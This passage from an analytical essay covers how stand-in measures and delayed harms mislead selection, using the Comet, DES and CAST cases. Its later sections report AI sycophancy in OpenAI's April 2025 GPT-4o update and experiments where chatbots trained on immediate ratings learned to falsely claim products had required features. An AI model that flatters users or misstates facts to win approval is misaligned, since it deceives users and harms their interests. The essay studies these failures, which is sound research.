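For some candidates, F depends on use rather than on years. Metal can break under repeated loads much smaller than the single load that would break it. Engineers call this fatigue, and the higher the stress in the metal, the fewer repetitions it withstands. Each flight of a pressurised airliner is one repetition, because the pressure inside stretches the cabin's skin as the aircraft climbs into thinner air, and the skin relaxes as the aircraft descends.

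In May 1952, the British de Havilland Comet became the first jet airliner to carry passengers. It cruised above 35,000 feet, twice as high as other airliners of the day, and its cabin had to hold a pressure difference of 8.25 pounds per square inch, about 50% more than usual. The Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) calls this working pressure difference P. The rules required a cabin to withstand 1⅓ P without permanent deformation and 2 P without breaking. De Havilland designed the cabin for 2½ P, more than the rules required, and tested sections of it to 2 P.

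The company relied on high pressure because its engineers believed, as did the Air Registration Board, which examined British aircraft for certification, that a cabin undamaged by 2 P would not fail from fatigue at P. They were using a short test to predict an effect that takes many flights to appear. They also pressurised the front test section to slightly more than P about 2,000 times, but only to check that it would hold pressure, and they expected the aircraft to make about 10,000 flights. Nobody in the industry realised that pressure cabins needed their own fatigue precautions until about the middle of 1952, when the Comet was already in service.

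In July 1953, while regulators were drafting a fatigue requirement, de Havilland began pressurising the same front section to its normal working pressure about 16,000 more times. The skin failed at the corner of a window after 18,000 cycles in all. No Comet had yet made more than about 800 pressurised flights, so the company concluded that the cabin was safe by an ample margin.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. Its operator, BOAC, suspended Comet passenger services, and a committee looked for possible causes. The committee thought fire the most likely one and considered fatigue mainly in the wings. De Havilland's designers still believed that the 18,000-cycle test had removed any doubt about the cabin, so the test also led the investigation away from the actual cause, cabin fatigue. Comets resumed service on 23 March after many modifications,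 none of them to guard against cabin fatigue. Sixteen days later another Comet crashed near Naples, killing all 21 people on board.

The Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, then put the cabin of a third Comet, Yoke Uncle, into a tank of water. Water hardly compresses, so a cabin full of it splits without exploding, and engineers can see where the split began. Pumps raised and lowered the pressure while jacks flexed the wings. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, five minutes of this put the cabin through the fatigue of a three-hour flight. Yoke Uncle had made 1,230 pressurised flights, and after the equivalent of 1,830 more, its cabin burst from a window corner. Strain gauges indicated that the stress there was probably above 40,000 pounds per square inch at working pressure, in a metal that breaks at about 65,000. De Havilland had calculated 28,000, but that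 was an average over two or three inches of skin. Wreckage that a fishing boat later recovered off Elba showed fatigue at the corner of a window in Yoke Peter's roof.

| Cabin | Pressurisations before failure | Highest earlier pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Yoke Yoke (Naples) | 900 | 1⅓ P |
| Yoke Peter (Elba) | 1,290 | 1⅓ P |
| Yoke Uncle (water tank) | 3,060 | 1⅓ P |
| De Havilland's front test section | 18,000 | 2 P |

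The last column explains much of the difference between the test section and the other cabins. At close to 2 P, the stress at the window corners was high enough to stretch the metal there permanently, while most of the skin sprang back. At working pressure, the stress at those corners was then lower than it would have been in a new cabin, so the strength test had relieved the weak spots that the fatigue test was supposed to find. The court of inquiry called this "at any rate a partial explanation", and its technical advisers pointed to other differences, such as a stiff bulkhead close to the section's windows. *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*, a history by the US Federal Aviation Administration, puts more weight on the overpressure and calls the reuse of the section "the significant misstep". Since 1956, British rules have required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that has not already undergone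 strength tests.

De Havilland's chief structural engineer, Robert Harper, knew that overpressure might lengthen the section's life, but thought that 18,000 cycles left plenty of room for error. The court found this reasonable given what people knew at the time. But the result also came from a single specimen. Cabins built to the same drawings vary, and the court accepted that at high stress the longest-lived may survive at least nine times as many cycles as the shortest-lived. The test section outlasted the planned 10,000 flights by a factor of 1.8, and it outlasted Yoke Yoke by a factor of 20. (Little of Yoke Yoke's wreckage was within reach, so the court could only infer that it had failed in the same way.)

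Inspection was also unlikely to give much warning. Atkinson, Winkworth and Norris (1962), in *Behaviour of Skin Fatigue Cracks at the Corners of Windows*, tested another Comet cabin and used an inverted periscope to watch its cracks grow. When a crack was a quarter of an inch long, about 90% of the life available without repairs had already gone. They found cracks that short only because they knew where to look and had removed the paint.

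The Comet's designers overlooked fatigue that they could have observed, although the aircraft is often used as an example of what testing cannot reveal. At five minutes per cycle, engineers could have put a fresh cabin through all 10,000 planned flights in about five weeks of continuous running. They would very probably have found the fault before the aircraft carried any passengers.

### DES

Some harms appear so late that no test completed before people made the choice could have detected them. Diethylstilbestrol (DES) is a cheap synthetic form of the hormone oestrogen, first made in Britain in 1938. By 1949 researchers had found that women with low oestrogen levels had more miscarriages and premature births, and concluded that a synthetic oestrogen should help. But low oestrogen could have been a symptom of a failing pregnancy rather than its cause. Olive Smith and George Smith, who worked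 out a schedule of rising doses, reported good results in 1949. *DES clinical experiment (prevention of late pregnancy complications), 1949* notes that significantly more of the treated mothers' full-term babies weighed over eight pounds. Doctors kept prescribing DES in pregnancy through the 1950s and 1960s.

The Smiths had not given their comparison group a placebo, but Dieckmann did in the trial reported in *Does the Administration of Diethylstilbestrol during Pregnancy have Therapeutic Value?* (1953). His team in Chicago gave DES to 840 pregnant women on the Smiths' schedule and an identical-looking placebo to 806 others. DES did not reduce miscarriage, premature birth, deaths of babies around the time of birth, or toxaemia, a dangerous complication of late pregnancy. George Smith told the meeting, "We also wish we had given a placebo to our controls." Olive Smith objected that she and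 George had never recommended the drug for every pregnancy, but Dieckmann had also analysed the data after adjusting his groups to match the Smiths'.

*Dangers of diethylstilboestrol* (1978), a later reanalysis of the trial's published figures, concluded that DES had significantly increased miscarriages, premature births and deaths of newborns. If this is correct, Dieckmann's team had evidence of immediate harm in its own tables but reported only a lack of benefit.

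Before 1966, Massachusetts General Hospital had no record of vaginal cancer in any patient younger than 50. Over the next three years, the gynaecologist Arthur Herbst saw clear cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a rare tumour of gland-forming cells, in women in their teens and early twenties. He noticed that their mothers reported taking DES during pregnancy, and he and two colleagues designed a study to test the connection.

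Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer (1971), in *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, matched each of eight patients with four controls, women without the cancer who had been born in the same hospital within five days of her. They interviewed all the mothers about the drugs they had taken, bleeding, earlier miscarriages, smoking, X-rays and other possible causes. Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES while pregnant, and none of the 32 controls' mothers had. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, then in each of those seven groups of five, the one mother who took it would have a one in five chance of being the patient's mother. The chance of that happening in all seven groups is (1/5)^7, or about 1 in 78,000.

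Bleeding and earlier miscarriages were also more common among the patients' mothers, though the association was weaker. Since doctors prescribed DES for those problems, either the drug or the troubled pregnancies could have caused the cancer. The researchers thought the drug was the more likely cause and advised against giving it to pregnant women, but asked for more data. The US Food and Drug Administration acted against DES in pregnancy the same year, and later studies confirmed the link.

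Eight patients were enough because the researchers began with the cancer and worked back to the drug. A trial starts with the drug and has to wait for the cancer, which in this case is slow to appear and rare. According to *The effects in the human of diethylstilbestrol (DES) use during pregnancy* (1987), doctors had diagnosed it at ages from 7 to 35, most often between 14 and 22, in roughly one exposed daughter in 1,000. Dieckmann's 840 treated women would have had about 420 daughters, so he could have expected less than half a case even if he had followed every daughter to middle age. With 84,000 treated women, he could have expected about 42 cases eventually, but none by the end of the trial, when the daughters would still have been newborns. Working back from patients avoids the need for a huge trial, but it is possible only after some people have developed the disease.

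Doctors therefore could not have observed the cancer when they adopted DES, which makes it one of the best examples for premise 2 of the argument. But they did not need to know about the cancer to stop prescribing DES. From 1953 they had good evidence that it did not help, and a useless drug is not worth even a small unknown risk. In the earlier model, its S was zero or below, so a selector who took S seriously would have rejected it without knowing L.

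Many doctors still prescribed DES after Dieckmann's trial. Warsh (2023) writes that it began to lose favour with obstetricians after the trial, "although perhaps not soon enough". One of the Smiths remained convinced that it had "saved many babies", and the Smiths' standing in the field apparently counted for more than the trial. Heinonen (1972), in *Diethylstilbestrol in Pregnancy*, used market research data to estimate that 10,000 to 16,000 girls born each year in the United States from 1960 to 1970 had probably been exposed in the womb. At one case per 1,000, ten years of such births would lead to 100 to 160 cancers. Those exposures came after Dieckmann's trial, so the selectors could have prevented them by acting on evidence they already had.

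This defence of selection depends on DES having been useless. If it had prevented one miscarriage in five, Dieckmann's trial would have supported its use, more women would have taken it, and some of their daughters would have developed the same cancer. Testing carefully for early benefits protects people from a drug's slow harms only when the drug happens to fail that test.

DES may also have caused delayed harm to the mothers who took it. In a British follow-up, *Randomised trial of high doses of stilboestrol and ethisterone in pregnancy* (1980), four women who had taken the hormones during pregnancy reported malignant breast disease, compared with none in the untreated group. Four cases among roughly 80 treated women are weak evidence, but they fit other findings on oestrogen and breast cancer, and suggest that the tumour takes 15 years or more to become apparent.

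### Making slow effects appear sooner

If waiting takes too long, a selector can try accelerated testing, which speeds up the process that causes the harm. If the process runs a times as fast, a test of length T can show F(aT) of the harm instead of F(T). With a tenfold speed-up, a two-year test of the drug with exponential onset would show F(20), or 63% of the harm, instead of 9.5%. For the harm with a minimum latency of 15 years, a two-year test would need a speed-up of more than 7.5 times to show any harm.

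The Comet tank test ran 36 times faster than real flight because it left out the hours of level flight, when the pressure stays constant. This is valid only if damage depends on how many times the pressure rises and falls, not on how long the cabin stays pressurised or how old it is. That is a good approximation for metal fatigue, but the test would miss most corrosion, which needs time. The tank also left out engine vibration and some loads from take-off and landing. The head of the Establishment's structures department suggested that 3,060 flights in the tank might correspond to about 2,500 in service.

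The error can be larger when engineers simplify further. Atkinson and colleagues applied only cabin pressure, without flexing the wings. Their cabin first came close to bursting after about twice as many cycles as Yoke Uncle's did, and its cracks grew about a quarter as fast. Ordinary variation between cabins could account for a factor of two, so a comparison of two cabins doesn't prove much. Still, the authors concluded that the usual simplifications are likely to make tests overestimate how long a structure will last in service, and that engineers should allow for this.

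Engineers can also speed up fatigue by using a heavier load, since higher stress breaks metal in fewer cycles. This works only if the heavier load causes the same damage as the normal one, but faster. That assumption can fail, as it did with de Havilland's test section, where a few applications of nearly twice the working pressure changed the metal at the window corners and made it last longer.

A selector therefore needs to know what the delay depends on, and to check the accelerated test against cases where the effect has already appeared at normal speed. Engineers can do both fairly well for fatigue, because they can count cycles and compare their tests with parts that have failed in service.

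The cancer caused by DES would have been much harder to speed up. Almost all the patients had already begun to menstruate, which suggests that the tumour depends on changes that come with puberty. A larger dose might have caused more tumours, but it would not have made girls reach puberty sooner. Experiments on animals that mature in weeks could have shortened the wait, if DES affects their tissues as it does human tissues and the delay is shorter in animals with shorter lives. Herbst and his colleagues called for animal experiments in 1971, when researchers had human cases to compare them with. Doctors choosing DES in 1949 had no such cases, so they could not have known how far to trust a reassuring result in mice.

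## Early measures that stand in for later results

A selector who can neither wait for an outcome nor make it come sooner can use a *stand-in measure*, an early result that usually goes with the later outcome and is measured in its place. Medical researchers call this a surrogate endpoint. For example, doctors want drugs for high blood pressure to prevent strokes and heart attacks, which may take ten years to show. Whether a drug lowers blood pressure is clear within weeks, and regulators in many countries may approve it on that evidence. Similarly, cancer researchers often record whether tumours shrink instead of whether patients live longer. As Yin, Liu and colleagues explain in *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016), the real outcome may be expensive or inconvenient to record, or may take too long.

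AI developers have the same reasons to use early measures. A chatbot's users can click thumbs-up a second after reading an answer, but may need months to find out whether the advice was good.

People usually pick a stand-in because it correlates with the outcome. For example, people with high blood pressure have more strokes, and lowering blood pressure generally prevents some of them. But a correlation among past cases does not guarantee that a new candidate that improves the measure will also improve the outcome.

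### When the measure improves and the outcome gets worse

Suppose 1,000 people have recently had a heart attack, and half of them have frequent irregular heartbeats. Within a year, 10% of the people with irregular beats die, and 4% of the others. A new drug stops the irregular beats in 400 of the 500 people who have them. If the beats cause the extra deaths, the drug should save 24 lives. But suppose it also strains the heart in a way unrelated to the beats, which raises everyone's risk of dying by five percentage points.

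| | With irregular beats | Without irregular beats | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 500 people, 10% die | 500 people, 4% die | 70 |
| Drug, as doctors expect | 100 people, 10% die | 900 people, 4% die | 46 |
| Drug, with the strain on the heart | 100 people, 15% die | 900 people, 9% die | 96 |

The drug causes 26 additional deaths, even though it affects the heartbeat exactly as doctors hoped. Among people taking the drug, the death rate is still six percentage points lower for those with regular heartbeats, so a doctor who saw only treated patients would have no reason to suspect harm. A larger trial that recorded only heartbeats would not reveal the harm either. Researchers would have to count deaths among people who took the drug and compare them with deaths among people who did not.

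Statisticians use the term *surrogate paradox* for cases where a treatment makes a later outcome worse even though, on average, the treatment improves an early measure and improving that measure improves the outcome.

The paradox can arise even if a drug affects survival only through the measure. Yin and colleagues give an example from earlier work by Chen and others, which uses invented figures for a heart-rhythm drug. Out of 1,000 patients, 300 depend on a regular heartbeat, and 98% of them survive if they have one, while none survive without it. Of the other 700, 98% or 99% survive either way. Without the drug, nearly all of the 300 have a regular heartbeat, and hardly any of the 700 do. The drug gives a regular heartbeat to nearly all of the 700, but it reduces the share among the 300 from 98% to 79%. Overall, the proportion of patients with a regular heartbeat rises from 31% to 93%,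 while the number of survivors falls from 974 to 925. The figures are extreme, but a drug could plausibly restore a regular heartbeat mostly in patients who didn't need one to survive.

The statistician VanderWeele proposed three questions to ask before trusting an early measure as a stand-in for a later outcome. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* recommends them to researchers in neurology. Might the treatment do harm through a path that doesn't involve the measure? Might the measure and the outcome be correlated only because something else causes both? Might the people whose measure improves with treatment be different from those whose outcome depends on the measure? The second possibility is easy to overlook. If a badly scarred heart causes both irregular beats and early death, a drug that stops the irregular beats will save nobody, and even a slight side effect will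 make it worse than no treatment.

Answering these questions takes some knowledge of how the treatment works. Selection was appealing because the selector didn't need that knowledge. A selector who relies on a stand-in loses part of that advantage, because they now need a correct theory of how the measure, the outcome and the candidate are connected.

Yin and colleagues offer a test that relies more on data. In its simplest form, the measure and the outcome are both either good or bad, and the treatment works only through the measure. A selector can rule out the paradox if the average effect of the measure on the outcome is greater than

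P(measure bad, with treatment) + P(measure and outcome both good, without treatment)

In the example of the 1,000 patients, this threshold is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. The effect of a regular heartbeat on survival is only 0.30, so the test rightly gives no reassurance. (Meeting a second threshold would also be enough, but it is higher in this case.) To use the test, the selector needs an earlier study that recorded the real outcome, which may not exist for a new kind of candidate, and an estimate of how strongly the measure affects that outcome. Statisticians are still working on how far such results carry over from one study to the next. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) cites work by Hsiao and others on what happens when the new study departs from the assumptions of the old one.

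### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

The best-known case of the paradox also involves heartbeats. After a heart attack, many people have premature beats that begin in the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers. These beats are a risk factor for death, and doctors often treated them with drugs, as Echt, Liebson and colleagues note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). Doctors reasoned that fewer premature beats should mean fewer sudden deaths.

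Flecainide did very well by that measure. *Effect of Flecainide in Idiopathic Premature Ventricular Contractions and the Induced Cardiomyopathy* describes a 1983 study of 35 patients in which a single injection stopped every premature beat in all of them, for between one hour and a day. The US Food and Drug Administration approved flecainide in 1985 for sustained ventricular tachycardia, a more dangerous rhythm. But according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, particularly in people who already had heart disease.

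The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to test whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. Its organisers chose the drugs encainide, flecainide and moricizine largely because these had suppressed the beats well in earlier studies. They therefore used a stand-in measure, beat suppression, to select the drugs and then tested them on the real outcome, survival.

Doctors also used the stand-in, suppression of premature heartbeats, to choose the patients. Before the comparison began, they gave the drugs openly and looked for patients who responded. The American College of Cardiology's summary, *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (2010), reports that 2,309 patients enrolled. A copy of the trial's registry entry kept by the software company Veeva lists 1,727 responders who went on to the comparison. The trial then randomly assigned each of them to a drug or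 a placebo. A drug had already suppressed premature beats in all of these patients, so if suppression saved lives, it should have done so here.

In April 1989 the organisers stopped giving encainide and flecainide because too many patients were dying. In the final analysis, reported by NEJM Journal Watch, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died after an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

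| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 | 26 |

Of the people given the drugs, 8.3% died, compared with 3.5% of those not given them, or about one extra death for every 21 people treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent.

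No other early warning sign would have been much more reliable. Patients on the drugs had no more fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks or non-fatal dangerous rhythms than patients on placebo, so a selector who used one of these measures instead of premature beats would have concluded that the drugs were harmless. The drugs seem to have made such events more likely to kill but not more frequent, and the investigators could not explain how.

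The comparison may even have understated the danger, because it left out anyone who died or became seriously ill while doctors were still looking for responders, and nobody in that phase received a placebo. For moricizine, a later stage of the trial did compare the first two weeks of treatment with placebo. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, a paper on the trial's rationale, reports excess cardiac deaths in those two weeks and little prospect of a long-term benefit to make up for them. The organisers stopped moricizine in August 1991. Two other drugs had already suppressed premature beats and killed people, which could mean that either those drugs or the measure was bad. The organisers had bet on the first explanation when they continued with moricizine, which had done well on the same measure.

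Yin and colleagues repeat Moore's estimate that flecainide caused more than 50,000 deaths in general use. The number is a rough guess, extrapolated rather than counted. The trial is much firmer evidence, but only for a particular group of patients. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the trial's result too broadly, to patients with heart conditions it didn't study.

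Unlike the cancers caused by DES, these deaths came quickly. CAST took 22 months from the first enrolment to the decision to stop encainide and flecainide. Doctors could have learned of the danger before prescribing the drugs widely to heart attack patients, so this was an overlooked effect, missed because the stand-in seemed to make a trial that measured deaths unnecessary.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

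OpenAI twice used early measures in place of later results in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, first when training the candidates and then when choosing which to release.

OpenAI trained the model using several measures at once to score its responses, called reward signals. It had candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately. One added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a new reward signal.

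The clicks are a reasonable stand-in for a helpful answer. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users also tend to like being agreed with. The company initially assessed that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. This also explains how each change could do well when tested separately. Suppose the main signal can offset up to ten units of push towards flattery, and each of three changes adds four. Any one or two of them would cause no trouble, but all three together would.

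*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes how the company tested a ChatGPT update. Engineers had made many versions, and the company gave the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety to some users in A/B tests. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

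The A/B test was much less independent of the earlier results than it seemed. It measured thumbs-up clicks, preferences between responses, and patterns of use, and the training had just rewarded the model for earning thumbs-up clicks. A version that had learned to flatter would therefore win the A/B test for the same reason it had scored well in training. When a selector chooses among candidates using nearly the same measure that shaped them, a high score adds little new evidence.

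The Model Behavior team, which looks after ChatGPT's tone, judged HH in a different way and was less impressed. It thought HH prolonged conversations too much and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's account described this warning vaguely, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a discussion channel specifically about sycophancy. If the employees are right, the people who chose HH had heard a fairly specific objection and relied on the numbers instead.

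OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The most vocal users complained at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. By Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

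The restored version, GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding. A milder form of the problem therefore lasted until August, when OpenAI made the less sycophantic GPT-5 the default. It later retired GPT-4o.

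In its first, short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That can't be the whole explanation, because the flattery was obvious within a weekend, without any long-term data. The effect was observable, but OpenAI first overlooked it and then gave it too little weight, as described earlier. Testing for it was also feasible, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

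The slower effects on people are harder to classify. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. HH was in use for only a few days, so it can account for few of these cases at most, and a collection of cases cannot show how many crises would have happened anyway. An A/B test that records clicks and return visits could not have revealed such harm, however long it ran, and might well have counted some of the harm as success, because a person who is becoming obsessed comes back every day.

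Before April, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month. The findings were published in March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or distressed people may use a chatbot more. VanderWeele's question about common causes applies here too. Some people at the company thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Still, it was a reason to doubt that more daily use meant more benefit, and the company went on to choose the version that users returned to most.

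OpenAI has since said that it will block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy. Those are the right fixes for the two failures that weekend, but OpenAI still has an incentive to favour the old measure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

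### Feedback given before and after the outcome

In the GPT-4o case, nobody can go back and measure how much each version helped or harmed its users. In an experiment, researchers can define the real outcome and track it while a model trains on the stand-in.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the reward that a model learns to maximise as "only a surrogate" for what people actually value. A toy example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how a surrogate can correlate well with quality and still favour the worst answer. A model can give three answers, with true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. It gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. The reward is 60% true quality and 40% an irrelevant feature that only the third answer has, in full. The rewards are therefore 0.54, 0.36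 and 0.64. Weighted by how often the model gives each answer, reward and quality have a correlation of about 0.8. Yet maximising the reward leads to the third answer, the worst of the three.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, looked for this effect in a simulated shop. A user who rates a chatbot at the end of a conversation gives what they call *foresight* feedback, because the rating depends on how the user expects things to turn out. A user who first acts on the advice and sees the result gives *hindsight* feedback. The chatbot can influence foresight feedback just by talking. If it persuades a customer that a television has every feature they want, it gets a high rating whether or not this is true.

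In each simulated scenario, a customer chooses among three products, such as televisions. The customer has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution, and wants to pay as little as possible. The chatbot has a sheet listing each product's price and eight features, some of them left unspecified. The customer cannot see the features and has to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B, a large language model, played the customer, and two much smaller models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, served as the chatbots.

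Liang and colleagues scored the real outcome by the customer's utility, which is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the purchase lacks the required feature. If the purchase has the feature, the utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. In one scenario, two televisions had 8K resolution, one at $1,438 and one at $1,860. Buying the cheaper one scores 1, and buying the more expensive one scores about 0.77.

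The same scenario included a $1,010 television whose resolution the sheet did not specify. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that it was the cheapest television with 8K resolution, and the customer bought it.

As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose steadily and utility fell. The results below are for Llama-2-7B, with ratings rescaled from −1 to 1. Two common training methods are PPO, which keeps generating new answers and scoring them with a learned reward, and DPO, which learns directly from a fixed set of comparisons.

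| Training method and feedback | Satisfaction rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, simulated hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, simulated hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

A rating of 0.97 is about 4.9 on the original five-point scale, so the customers were almost perfectly happy. But an average utility of −0.71 is possible only if at least 71% of them bought something without the feature they had asked for, which left them worse off than if they had bought nothing.

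For the hindsight rows, Liang and colleagues changed only when the feedback came. The customer decided what to buy, a language model simulated the outcome, and the customer gave feedback after learning whether the product met the requirement. A chatbot trained this way gains much less from an unfounded claim, because the customer learns whether the claim was true before giving a rating. The simulation does not need to be very accurate, because its mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot says. The chatbot therefore cannot improve its score by causing more of them. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot model itself to simulate outcomes, utility under PPO was still +0.12.

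*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, examined what the chatbots had learned by recording how often they said that a product had the feature the customer wanted.

| What the chatbot's sheet showed | Said yes, before training | Said yes, after training on immediate ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
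| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the chatbot was about seven times as likely to say yes when a product had the feature as when it didn't, so a yes was strong evidence for the customer. After training, it was only 1.4 times as likely. The researchers estimated the chatbot's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to different answers, and found that its beliefs had changed far less than its claims. It had mostly stopped reporting what it believed, rather than become confused about the products.

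### What people said after they bought

The customers so far were all simulated, but Liang and colleagues also recruited 200 people online to shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B. Each person rated the chatbot, and those who had bought something then learned whether it met the requirement. Everyone then rated the chatbot again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
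|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row shows what an ordinary A/B test would have recorded. With about 100 people in each group, a gap of 0.05 could easily be due to chance, so the selector would have either called it a tie or released the worse chatbot because of its tiny lead. The early ratings barely reflected the large difference in how well the two chatbots served people.

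The experiment has limits. The models were small even for their time and are far behind today's. The training relied on a simulated customer. Liang and colleagues checked it against real people in only ten scenarios, although it matched the majority's preference in all ten. The human shoppers spent no money of their own and made their hindsight judgments within a session of about five minutes.

A model can exploit whatever the hindsight leaves out. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two dishwashers had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight mentioned only the $950 one, and the customer bought it. Customers learned only whether their purchase met the requirement, so the feedback didn't penalise the chatbot for hiding a cheaper option.

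Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight becomes more reliable the more future steps it covers. If each step counts for γ times as much as the step before, where γ is slightly less than one, then N steps of hindsight leave out at most a share γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference in value between two courses of action. With γ at 0.9, 20 steps leave out at most 11%. With γ at 0.99, they may leave out as much as 81%. The guarantee is therefore strong for a selector who cares little about the distant future, but weak for one who worries about late consequences.

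A more basic limit is that a simulator can show only the consequences it can predict. In the shop, prediction was easy because the product sheet stated whether a television had 8K resolution. No simulation in 1949 would have shown doctors that DES could cause cancer in patients' daughters, because nobody knew. Simulated hindsight is still valuable because it removes a chatbot's incentive to mislead people about known consequences.

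### Waiting for real outcomes

The alternative is to collect feedback after people have really acted, which Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) did with a browser extension in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*. The extension prompts users to rate a chatbot's answer immediately, on qualities such as usefulness, accuracy and trustworthiness. If a user later does something related, such as booking the trip they had asked about, it prompts them to say whether they would now rate the answer differently. In a two-week trial, eight people had 182 conversations, 71 of which led to a second rating. Trust changed most clearly, usually downwards, and participants attributed this to things like checking other sources.

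This fits what Liang and colleagues found, but it is weak evidence. Trust was one of six qualities that users rated, and its change had a p-value of 0.045. If none of the six had really changed and they were independent, at least one would still give a result that strong about 24% of the time. The trial mainly showed that researchers can collect such ratings from people in daily life.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that measured effects outside the conversation. Its 1,364 participants included a group with no chatbot. The others discussed personal matters every other day for three weeks with either a sycophantic chatbot that affirmed their views or a neutral one that gave several perspectives. People found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful and felt better after talking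 to it. By the end, however, its users were less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with other people.

The difference is small, and the researchers had classed this measure as exploratory before the study began. But they randomly assigned people to the chatbots, so the difference cannot be explained by lonely people choosing to talk to a chatbot more, unlike the result of the study of heavy ChatGPT users. In a separate study, 500 people tried unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% said they would most like to continue with the sycophantic one, so a company choosing by user preference would have released it.

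*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to serve people's well-being, notes that developers rarely measure longer-term outcomes and find them hard to turn into training signals. OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction partly addresses this, but how well it works depends on what people are satisfied with. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly understood by the sycophantic chatbot, so asking them about it for longer would only have made it look better. The downside appeared when the researchers asked about the rest of people's lives.

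## Effects that depend on where the candidate is used

A selector can measure the right outcome for long enough and still misjudge a candidate if people later use it in conditions unlike those of the test. An effect *depends on context* if the same candidate produces it more often in some situations than in others. The context is everything around the candidate that can change what it does, such as the weather, the machine it is part of, or the person using it.

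If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of use that take place in each situation, and h₁, h₂ and so on are the chances of harm in each, the overall harm rate is

H = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

A test also produces an average of this kind, but with its own weights. Suppose a company tests a new braking system on 10,000 trips, 5% of them on icy roads, and then sells it in a region where 40% of trips are on icy roads.

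| | Dry roads | Icy roads | All trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips in the test | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Brake failures in the test | 19 | 20 | 39 |
| Failure rate in the test | 0.2% | 4% | 0.39% |
| Share of trips in use | 60% | 40% | 100% |
| Contribution to the failure rate in use | 0.12% | 1.6% | 1.72% |

The overall test result, 0.39%, is less than a quarter of the rate that customers will experience. The company can correct it before selling anything by multiplying each situation's failure rate by its share of trips in use and adding the results, as in the last row. The corrected figure is a much better guide than 0.39%, but it relies heavily on 20 failures. Allowing for chance, the rate in use could be anywhere from about 1.1% to 2.6%.

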